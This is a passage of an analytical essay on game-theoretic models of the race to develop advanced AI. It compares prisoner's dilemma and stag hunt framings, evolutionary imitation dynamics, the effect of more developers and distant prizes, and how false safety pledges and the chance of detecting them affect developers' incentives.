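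Antal and colleagues prove that the condition also determines which choice is more common in the long run, for any payoffs, any strength of imitation and any rate of random switching. They assume that all developers are equally likely to meet, that payoffs from different meetings add up, that imitation depends only on differences in payoff, and that random switches are equally likely in both directions. A Nash analysis depends only on what a developer itself would gain by switching, so it requires none of these assumptions.

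The two approaches can disagree even about a single pair of developers. Suppose both are safe and the disaster probability is 80 per cent. A developer that switches to unsafe development lowers its own expected payoff from 51 to 30.5, so a rational developer would not switch. But if it switches by mistake, its rival's payoff falls to 0.6, and a rival that imitates success will copy the mistake. This effect is strongest in small populations. Under the exact condition of Antal and colleagues, the threshold for safety is a disaster probability of 78 per cent in a population of 100, 84 per cent in a population of five, and above 99 per cent with only two developers.

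Antal and colleagues note that when imitation is strong and random switches are rare, a population can stay in one equilibrium for a very long time. At a disaster probability of 70 per cent, an industry that began with safe development might therefore continue with it until the race was over, even though unsafe development is risk-dominant.

Other ways of learning can favour the safe equilibrium. Miękisz's *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* compares two older models. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, players compare average payoffs against the whole population, and the risk-dominant choice wins in the long run. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, each player meets only one opponent before comparing payoffs. Two safe developers in an unsafe population might meet by chance and earn 51 each while everyone else earns 23.1, and the others would then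 copy them. If mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough, this model selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

Miękisz shows that the result depends on population size. When the probability of disaster is 70 per cent, unsafe development still prevails in populations of ten or fewer, the relevant size for leading AI developers. It can also prevail in very large populations if developers revise their choices one at a time and continue to make mistakes at a fixed rate.

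The equilibrium also depends on attitudes to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies players who usually choose the best response to the current population but sometimes err. Players who care only about expected payoffs settle on the risk-dominant choice. Sufficiently risk-seeking players settle on the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and sufficiently risk-averse ones on the choice with the better worst case. At a 70 per cent disaster probability, the worst-case payoff is 0.6 for a safe developer and 23.1 for an unsafe one, so caution about the rival leads to unsafe development. However, 23.1 is an average over disaster and no disaster, so a developer that also disliked the risk of disaster would value unsafe development less.

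### More developers

Adding rivals does not change the value of p_r above which all developers prefer a safe race to an unsafe one. If all N developers are safe, each gets B/(NW) from the prize, and if all are unsafe, each gets psB/(NW). Both amounts are divided by N, so the threshold is 1 − 1/s for any number of developers.

The temptation to cut safety grows with N, because a developer that is alone in doing so wins the whole prize instead of one Nth of it. It expects psB/W, so a safe race is an equilibrium only if 1/N ≥ ps, which means

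p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(Ns)

For risk dominance, Han and colleagues treat every possible number of unsafe rivals, from none to N − 1, as equally likely. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only when there are none. An unsafe developer has the prize to itself in that case, half of it if one rival is unsafe, a third if two are, and so on. Its shares add up to H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, and safety is risk-dominant when 1/N > psH_N, or

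p_r > 1 − 1/(N H_N s)

At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Developers | All prefer a safe race | A safe race is an equilibrium | Safety is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 33% | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

Adding developers to the race widens the dilemma zone, and most of the added range is a prisoner's dilemma. With five developers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of disaster is between 33 and 87 per cent, and a coordination problem only between 87 and 94 per cent. A remedy that relies on trust alone therefore works over a narrower range than it does with two developers.

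The risk-dominance threshold of 94 per cent applies to a developer that has no idea how common unsafe development is. If a developer instead thinks each of its four rivals is independently 50 per cent likely to be safe, safety has the higher expected payoff only when the probability of disaster is above about 98 per cent. With a single rival, the two assumptions are equivalent.

Coordination is also more fragile in a larger race. As long as only the prize counts, one unsafe rival makes unsafe development the best response for everyone else. At a disaster probability of 90 per cent, safety is the better choice in a race of five only if each rival is independently at least 87 per cent likely to be safe. In a race of two, the threshold for the one rival is about 17 per cent. Actual players may not follow this pattern. Pham and colleagues had language models play races of three to five and found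 no steady change in unsafe choices as the group grew.

### When the prize is distant

If the prize is a million steps away, the payoffs from each round determine whether safe or unsafe development is better. Two safe developers get about 1 each, and two unsafe developers get 2p each. If only one is safe, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 2.4p. The next table compares the thresholds for the distant and near prizes, assuming unsafe developers are never detected.

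| Statement | Prize 100 steps away | Prize a million steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer a safe race | above 34% | above 50% |
| Both safe is an equilibrium | above 67% | above 58% |
| Both unsafe is an equilibrium | below 99% | below 70% |
| Imitation favours always safe over always unsafe | above 78% | above 64% |
| Imitation favours conditionally safe over always unsafe | above 77% | above 25% |

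A distant prize makes safety easier to sustain, mainly because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival no longer loses everything that matters. Above 70 per cent, safety is the dominant choice.

Conditional safety now makes a large difference, though it hardly helped when the prize was near. Over a very long race, a conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival averages almost exactly 2 per round, because the half step it lost at the start hardly matters.

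This reverses the dilemma. When the probability of disaster is between 25 and 50 per cent, imitation favours conditional safety over unsafe development, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe. At 40 per cent, each earns 1 in a safe race but would earn 1.2 in an unsafe one. Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is distant, policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking. The conclusion is stronger with more developers, because each bears the full cost of safety but gets a smaller share of the market. With b = 6, two developers do better in a safe race if the probability of disaster is above 33 per cent, but five do better only if it is above 83 per cent.

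The conclusion has two weaknesses. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so harm to users or the public doesn't count against an unsafe race. Their payoff table also gives a conditionally safe developer no risk of disaster when its rival is always unsafe, although it is itself unsafe in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its payoff would be 2p instead of 2. Imitation would then favour conditional safety only when the risk of disaster is above 50 per cent, which is also where a safe race becomes better for both, so the range in which developers are too cautious would disappear.

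### When disaster is shared

When risk is fully shared, an unsafe developer's disaster also wipes out its rival. A conditionally safe developer then gets 2p, and its threshold in the race to a distant prize rises from 25 to 50 per cent. For a developer that is always safe, the threshold rises from 64 to 74 per cent. Sharing the risk therefore makes unsafe development more common. Han and colleagues welcome the higher thresholds because they allow more of the risk-taking that raises the developers' payoffs.

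When the prize is near, sharing hardly moves the thresholds for a safe equilibrium or for risk dominance, whether there are two developers or more. It does change the upper limit for the unsafe equilibrium. With sharing, a safe developer with an unsafe rival expects 0.6p instead of 0.6, and 0.6p is less than 77p for any positive p. It therefore remains an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe at every disaster probability below 1, and the same is true when the prize is distant.

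Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and their result is more hopeful when a disaster would harm both. At a low rate of danger, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At an intermediate rate both are equilibria, and at a high rate only restraint is. A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger to both by pausing, whereas a safe developer in Han and colleagues' race cannot reduce its rival's risk.

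### Unequal developers

The thresholds so far apply to developers that start level. Suppose instead that one is 40 steps ahead in a race of 100. The leader needs 60 more rounds if it is safe, while an unsafe rival needs 67, so the leader wins even if only the rival is unsafe. The leader would win sooner if it were unsafe too, but it would risk disaster, and it is better off doing so only if the disaster probability is below about 33 per cent. The follower cannot win whether it is safe or unsafe, so it competes only for current sales. Against a safe leader, it does better to be safe once the disaster probability is above 58 per cent. At 60 per cent, both developers therefore choose safety, whereas two level developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A lead of less than about 33 steps is too small for this result, because an unsafe rival would overtake a safe leader before the finish.

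Developers can also differ in how many rivals they have. When Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled this with unequally connected networks, unsafe development was rarer, and the dilemma zone for a near prize shrank but did not disappear. The effect of unequal connections almost vanished when they divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, which suggests that it comes from the large total payoffs of the best-connected developers, or *hubs*.

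A rough calculation shows how this could work. At a disaster probability of 50 per cent, a safe hub with 50 safe neighbours collects 50 × 51 = 2,550 per round. An unsafe hub can collect more at first, but its total falls to 50 × 38.5 = 1,925 once its neighbours have copied it. Imitation therefore lowers an unsafe hub's payoff, while a successful safe hub and its imitators all keep earning high payoffs.

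Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. With a near prize, this sharply reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone, and reduced it much more gradually where taking risks benefited everyone. With a distant prize, making just the largest hub permanently safe in a population of 1,000 was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. This happened even at low disaster probabilities, where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

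These results fit an industry with many separate contests better than a single race to AGI. A hub in the model runs a separate race against each neighbour and can win a prize in every one, so its many connections give it a high total payoff. In a race with only one prize, more rivals would reduce a safe developer's chance of winning.

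## What winning, losing and disaster are worth

In the races considered so far, a developer's worst outcome was ending up with almost nothing, so losing to a rival counted as about as bad as perishing along with it. Governments may see a large difference between the two. Which game they are in depends on how they value winning, a safe rival's victory, an unsafe rival's victory and a disaster for all. If an unsafe rival wins, its system may work and let the rival dominate, or it may cause the disaster.

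Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, but that it is against any laboratory's interest to slow down alone. These facts fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, since slowing down alone is a mistake in both.

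Developers are racing, but that doesn't settle whether racing is in their interest, because people can race hard when it isn't. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents.

### When racing dominates

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equal countries that choose, once and at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other adopts it later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability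 x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Both countries know these values and agree on them.

The numbers in the last column are invented, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.1 and c = 20.

| | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | (A + B)/2 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 72 |
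| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 40 |
| At baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 8 |

Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 32. If the shared cost c is higher than 32, both countries staying at baseline is also an equilibrium, and the better one. Both accelerating remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does, and gains 32 by accelerating too.

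Since c is an average loss, a value of 32 could mean a 10 per cent chance of losing 320 or a 50 per cent chance of losing 64. Even if a developer that accelerated alone were certain to win, accelerating would be dominant only if c were less than half the difference between the payoffs for first and second place.

In the model, both countries suffer the full harm c even if the baseline country wins, although its AGI is supposed to be less risky. This makes sense for a war provoked by the race, but less sense for an AI system that escapes control. If only an accelerated winner caused the harm, staying at baseline would become the best response to an accelerating rival once c exceeded 320, and mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium.

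Abraham and colleagues also let the race last many rounds, each with the same chance of producing AGI, and the countries earn some income until it arrives. If the countries fix their pace at the start, this income makes restraint easier only if a country earns more when both stay at baseline than when it accelerates alone. In Han and colleagues' race, accelerating alone earns more.

The result changes more if each country can see the other accelerate and responds by accelerating permanently. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and income doesn't depend on pace. A country that accelerates first then has a head start for only one round. That head start is worth 3.2 instead of 32, so a shared cost above 3.2 is enough to deter it from accelerating.

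### States that put survival first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind the usual case for racing. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that states understand this and care most about survival.

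On these assumptions, they argue, racing threatens the survival it is meant to protect. A state that sees its rival close to such an advantage has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even under control, it would give the few people who ran it enough power to take over their own country. Each state would therefore prefer that neither built it, and would build only if it expected the other to. With the state's own payoff first, their illustrative numbers are:

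| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires much more trust. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would also hold back. If the risks of war and a domestic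 seizure of power raised the danger of building to 50 per cent, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. How good the checks must be therefore depends on how large the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

The danger of war depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though an attack becomes more likely if the rival's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Governments that dismiss superintelligence also have less reason to race for it.

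The ranking also depends on what a state wants from victory. If it wants only to survive, winning safely is no better than mutual restraint, and any danger is a reason not to build alone. A state that wants supremacy will accept some danger. If it values mutual restraint at 80, on a scale where safe victory is 100 and disaster is 0, it prefers to build alone if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent.

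### Changing one payoff at a time

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, begins with payoffs that make racing the dominant strategy and revises them in three steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
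| After doubting the advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI systems and a build-up of disruptions until society breaks down. Keeping AGI obedient to its developers would not by itself prevent any of these. Racing also weakens research on controlling AI, because doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability. A developer that cannot stop also gains little from tests that reveal a danger.

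The advantage of winning may be smaller than racers expect because a rival slightly behind may still be able to defend itself. Rivals can also steal the leading system or sabotage the project. Cooperation could lead to joint safety research and lower the risk of war.

The first revision leaves a prisoner's dilemma. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing stops being dominant after the second, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing then does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a developer still never does worse by racing. Only the last revision produces a stag hunt, and it is the most questionable. It includes the benefits of active cooperation in the payoff for mutual restraint, but two rivals that merely held back would not get those benefits.

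They could have reached the same result without that step. Most of the dangers also threaten a developer that races alone, but in the table they lower only the payoff for racing together. If they also lowered the payoff for racing alone by one, that payoff would be 2 after the second revision, and the game would already be a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. One side's decision to race may also persuade the other to race. With the final payoffs, racing is slightly better than holding back (1.6 against 1.5) if the rival is 30 per cent likely to hold back whatever the first side does. If holding back raises that likelihood to 50 per cent, it yields 2.5.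 This argument applies only when the rival can observe the decision and respond, so it doesn't apply when both choose at once.

### How bad disaster must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on how the loss from disaster compares with the gain from winning. The post answers two arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that arms control would be unstable because a lead of months could become permanent. Hunter Ash argues that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

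In the post's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone keeps control with probability 1 − q, in which case it gains W and its rival loses the same amount. With probability q it loses control, and both lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint when (1 − q)W > qD, which means

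q < W/(W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, as Ash's argument requires. It falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

In the next table, W is 10 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. The last column shows how sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back before holding back has a higher expected payoff.

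| Loss from disaster | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Rival races alone | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing always pays better |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −19 | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 200 | 0 | −11 | −20 | −29 | Stag hunt | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −91 | −100 | −109 | Stag hunt | 9% |

A larger loss makes racing alone unattractive, but joining a rival that is already racing improves the payoff by 9 in every row. The loss from disaster cancels out of this comparison, as in the earlier race with fully shared risk, leaving only the chance to dominate the rival instead of being dominated. Two developers that are each certain the other will race should therefore both race, even if they would lose 1,000 in a disaster.

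The post treats an agreement as feasible as soon as the race becomes a stag hunt, but an agreement near that point would be fragile. With a disaster loss of 90, a developer would have to be certain of its rival's restraint, and with a loss of 180, it would have to be 50 per cent sure. Fear of losing the race raises the confidence needed, though it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma because, as the post points out, the value of losing doesn't affect the threshold between them. If a rival's victory means a loss of 50 instead of 10, a developer facing a disaster loss of 200 must be 71 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, up from 45 per cent.

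The post infers that an agreement with China should be possible given the laboratory heads' own views, partly because Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, the inference holds only if they also think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The post calls that ratio conservative but quotes neither of them on it.

One commenter disputes the ratio, arguing that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from extinction because the winner might shape the whole future with resources far beyond Earth's. If the gain were ten times the loss, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma up to a 91 per cent chance of disaster. The commenter doubts that real decision-makers reason this way, but adds that a leader may hope superintelligence will defeat ageing, and so expect to die without it. The post's author replies that governments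 probably give little weight to this hope, though heads of laboratories may give it more. If so, companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in a stag hunt.

The same commenter suggests that a rival's victory may be tolerable because the rival shares many of the developer's values. If a developer loses nothing when its rival wins, the confidence needed when disaster is a loss of 200 drops from 45 to 29 per cent. But under that assumption, both sides would prefer a race to mutual restraint when the chance of disaster is below about 2.4 per cent.

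The author also concedes that the result changes if the loser's system can cause a disaster too. If each racer brings its own 10 per cent chance of disaster, a second racer raises the total from 10 to 19 per cent, and restraint becomes the best response even to a racing rival once the loss exceeds 100. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a loss of 90, so it is a stag hunt only between 90 and 100. If a loser's uncontrolled system caused disaster only one time in ten, racing together would remain an equilibrium up to a loss of 1,000.

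### What restraint gives up

In the LessWrong model, restraint means that nobody gets superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if two states both pause to make development safe, either can still win later, and equally capable states have even chances. A state that races against an equal, pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. The table shows how large the loss from catastrophe must be for two equal states, where a safe win is worth 1.

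| | Both pausing is an equilibrium | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, speed matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

At the same 15 per cent risk, mutual restraint is an equilibrium under the LessWrong formula only if the loss from disaster is at least 5.7 times the gain from winning, compared with 1.6 times here. Much of the disagreement about the game is therefore over how much a state would lose by pausing. A state that expects only a delay needs much less fear of disaster to hold back than one that expects to give up superintelligence.

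Racing together also stops being an equilibrium if the loss is large enough, because a pausing state still beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time. When it wins, it prevents the catastrophe the rival might have caused.

Unequal states may choose differently. Suppose the winner takes all, and one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Once the loss exceeds 1.4, this leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing against it until the loss reaches 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses while the weaker state races and wins about 38 per cent of the time.

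## What deception adds to the calculation

A developer can gain from a false promise of safety because the promise gives its rivals a reason to be safe too. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and colleagues add promises to their repeated race. Before the race, each of two developers can commit to safe development in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both commit, and a developer is punished only for breaking it, so one that never commits can work unsafely without penalty.

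### Five responses to a pledge

The model has five strategies. In their names, AS stands for safe and AU for unsafe, while "in" and "out" show whether the developer is willing to commit.

| Strategy | Commits? | With an agreement | Without an agreement | Punishes a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| AS-out | No | Does not arise | Safe | No |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
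| AU-out | No | Does not arise | Unsafe | No |
| PS | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |

AS-in corresponds to honest safety, AU-out to open unsafe development and AU-in to deception. An AS-in developer promises to be safe only if its rival signs too, so it breaks no promise by racing unsafely against a rival that refused. A PS developer is also honest, but it punishes a rival that cheats by slowing it down, which slows its own development somewhat. AS-in developers don't punish cheats, though they benefit if punishment by others deters cheating.

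### The payoffs of the three options

The next table gives a developer's average payoff per round when nobody punishes and pledging costs nothing. Han and colleagues do not present it in this form, but it follows from their rules and the payoffs of the two-developer race. As before, p is the probability of avoiding disaster.

| | Rival is honest | Rival is openly unsafe | Rival is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
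| **Developer is honest** | 51 | 77p | 0.6 |
| **Developer is openly unsafe** | 77p | 77p | 77p |
| **Developer is deceptive** | 152.4p | 77p | 77p |

An openly unsafe developer always gets 77p, because it never signs the pledge, so every rival in the table races unsafely against it. An honest developer gets 51 if its rival is also honest, but only 0.6 if its rival secretly breaks the pledge.

Deception has a higher expected payoff than open unsafe development only against an honest rival, where it yields 152.4p instead of 77p, because that rival's safety depends on the false pledge. An AS-out rival develops safely whatever happens, so an openly unsafe developer already gets 152.4p against it and would gain nothing by lying.

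### When deception is the only temptation

The next table shows what each option yields against an honest rival.

| Disaster probability | Honest | Openly unsafe | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| 70% | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 |

Below a disaster probability of about 34 per cent, refusing to pledge and pledging falsely both have a higher expected payoff than honesty. Above about 66.5 per cent, neither does. Between these thresholds, a developer with an honest rival would lose by refusing to pledge but gain by pledging falsely.

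Without pledges, developers in this range faced a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional agreement removes the temptation to cut safety openly, because the rival would then cut safety too, and this leaves deception as the only problem in this range. If deception were impossible, honest safety would have at least as high a payoff as open unsafe development everywhere above 34 per cent, and a simple agreement would solve the dilemma.

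That depends on the agreement lapsing as soon as one side stays out. A pledge without this condition is much weaker. Gan models three laboratories on the way from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. At the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. A voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up while the others stayed slow.

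When the probability of disaster is above 66.5 per cent, keeping a pledge is the best response to an honest rival, but a developer still has to judge whether its rival's pledge is honest. At 70 per cent, keeping the pledge has a higher expected payoff than breaking it if at least 81 per cent of the rivals that pledge are honest. In the race without pledges, at least 81 per cent of all rivals had to be safe for safe development to have the higher expected payoff. The agreement protects an honest developer from openly unsafe rivals, but not from those that pledge falsely. When a rival is openly unsafe, the agreement fails and the developer gets 23.1 whether its own pledge was honest or not, so these rivals don't affect the comparison.

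### How pledges collapse

Han and colleagues also deduct an amount per round from the payoff of every developer that commits, to account for the other options it gives up. Suppose this deduction is 1, whether or not the rival signs, and the disaster probability is 60 per cent.

| | Rival is honest | Rival is openly unsafe | Rival is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer is honest** | 50 | 29.8 | −0.4 |
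| **Developer is openly unsafe** | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| **Developer is deceptive** | 60.0 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

If both developers are honest, either can raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by secretly breaking its pledge. If both are deceptive, each gets 29.8 but could get 30.8 by not pledging, since a false pledge costs 1 and no longer leads the other developer to act safely. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for both to be openly unsafe. This holds for any positive cost of pledging and any disaster probability below about 66.5 per cent.

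No developer deceives anyone in this equilibrium, but the opportunity to deceive is enough to make honest pledges unattractive. An industry with no broken pledges may therefore still have a problem with deception. Raising the cost of making a pledge would not help, because honest and deceptive developers bear that cost equally. Only a cost that falls on those who break the pledge can separate them.

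Open unsafe development is not very secure either. If a developer thinks its rival has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being honest, and that the rival will otherwise be openly unsafe, its expected payoff is higher from pledging honestly than from not pledging. Its expected payoff is higher still from pledging falsely, so the collapse could begin again.

Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, found such a cycle in a different game. In a public goods game, players can pay into a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all members of the group. Flores and Han placed 10,000 players on a grid, where they played in groups of five with their neighbours and copied those who did well. When the pot grew very little and fines for breaking a pledge were low, players who pledged falsely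 displaced honest ones. Players who refused to pledge paid no fines, so they then displaced the false pledgers. Finally, the honest players returned, because they could form clusters in which everyone contributed and they contributed nothing in groups where too few had pledged.

The size of the fine determined how the cycle ended. A high enough fine eliminated the cheats and left only honest pledgers. If the fine was too low, the cheats declined so slowly that honest players could not recover, and hardly anyone contributed. The cycle depends partly on the grid, because honest players need neighbours like themselves. But a handful of AI developers that all compete with one another have no separate neighbourhoods.

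The idea of false pledgers comes from earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied players who pay to arrange a deal, refuse to play with anyone who declines it and receive compensation from anyone who breaks it. Once the compensation was large enough to deter cheats, raising it further made little difference. The cost of arranging the deal mattered more, because some players cooperated whenever someone else proposed a deal but never paid to propose one. Proposers who insisted on sharing this cost could succeed even when it was three times as high. Unlike these players, a developer cannot call off the AI race by refusing to play, so an honest developer in the later model races unsafely when its rival declines.

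### The chance of detection

In the 2021 model, a developer's unsafe work becomes known after one round, and punishment follows in the next. Real deception may last much longer or never be discovered. We can illustrate the difference this makes by adding a chance d that someone discovers the deception at the start of the race and slows the deceiver from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. The 2021 model does not include d, but Han and colleagues use this loss of speed in most of their examples.

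An honest rival moves at speed 1 and now wins. The deceiver is left with its share of the market, 0.5 × 4/1.5 = 1.33 per round. This payoff carries no risk of disaster, following the rule in Han and colleagues' earlier work on punishment, where an unsafe developer faces disaster only if it wins or ties. At a disaster probability of 60 per cent, deceiving an honest rival therefore yields

(1 − d) × 60.96 + d × 1.33

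The expected payoff from deception equals the honest payoff of 51 when d, the chance of detection, is about 0.167. This threshold would be 0.165 if the slowed developer still ran the full risk of disaster. So a developer that expects its rival to be honest should keep its pledge if the chance of detection is above roughly one in six.

The chance can be so small because successful deception adds about 10 to the honest payoff, while early detection subtracts about 50.

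No regulator or punisher is needed if the honest developer can respond by cutting safety too. The deceiver then gets 77p, as in any race between two unsafe developers. This penalty is milder, so the chance of detection has to be higher.

| Disaster probability | Detection needed if the deceiver is slowed to 0.5 | Detection needed if the rival becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 49% | 98% |
| 40% | 45% | 89% |
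| 50% | 34% | 67% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 65% | 4% | 9% |

If detection leads to a heavy loss of speed, a chance of detection of about one half is enough to deter deception in the range where deception is the only temptation. If detection leads only to an unsafe race, it has to be almost certain at the lower end of that range, because an unsafe race there is hardly worse for the deceiver than a safe one.

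Detection changes more than one cell of the payoff table. The next table assumes that the probability of disaster is 60 per cent, pledging costs nothing, and each deceiver has an independent 20 per cent chance of being caught and slowed.

| | Rival is honest | Rival is openly unsafe | Rival is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer is honest** | 51 | 30.8 | 20.8 |
| **Developer is openly unsafe** | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
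| **Developer is deceptive** | 49.0 | 30.8 | 30.1 |

It is now an equilibrium for both developers to be honest, since switching to deception would lower either one's payoff from 51 to 49. Against a deceptive rival, an honest developer now expects 20.8 instead of 0.6, because one time in five it wins the whole prize after the rival is slowed. But it is also an equilibrium for both developers to be openly unsafe. A developer that doubts its rival's honesty may also still prefer to deceive. For example, if it thinks a rival that pledges is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, it expects 35.9 from honesty and 39.6 from deception.

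All these figures assume that the deception is discovered at the start. A deceiver gains half a step on its honest rival in every round, and if someone slows it to 0.5 steps per round after n rounds, it will have completed 50 + n steps by the time the rival finishes its 100. It still wins if its deception stays hidden for more than 50 rounds. If nobody slows it, it finishes in about 67 rounds. The rival can respond by becoming unsafe too, but this works only if it does so at once, because at equal speeds the deceiver keeps any lead it has.

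The honest side has more time to respond if it starts out ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs about 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, and the leader can respond in that time. In an example with assumed values, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 in an open race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. Keeping the agreement therefore has the higher expected payoff once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

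The rival has reason to respond because resuming development gives it 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it 0.6. Racing is still an equilibrium in Gan's game too. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so deterring a government that compares expected payoffs takes much less monitoring than stopping one determined to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them.

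The same calculation applies to fines. Han and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that if cheats sometimes escape, deterrence depends on the compensation multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. At a disaster probability of 60 per cent, this product has to exceed about 10 per round. If deception is detected one time in five, the fine must be about 50, nearly everything an honest developer earns. If it is detected one time in 20, the fine must be about 200, which is more than even a successful deceiver earns and so may be impossible to collect.

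### What happens at each level of risk

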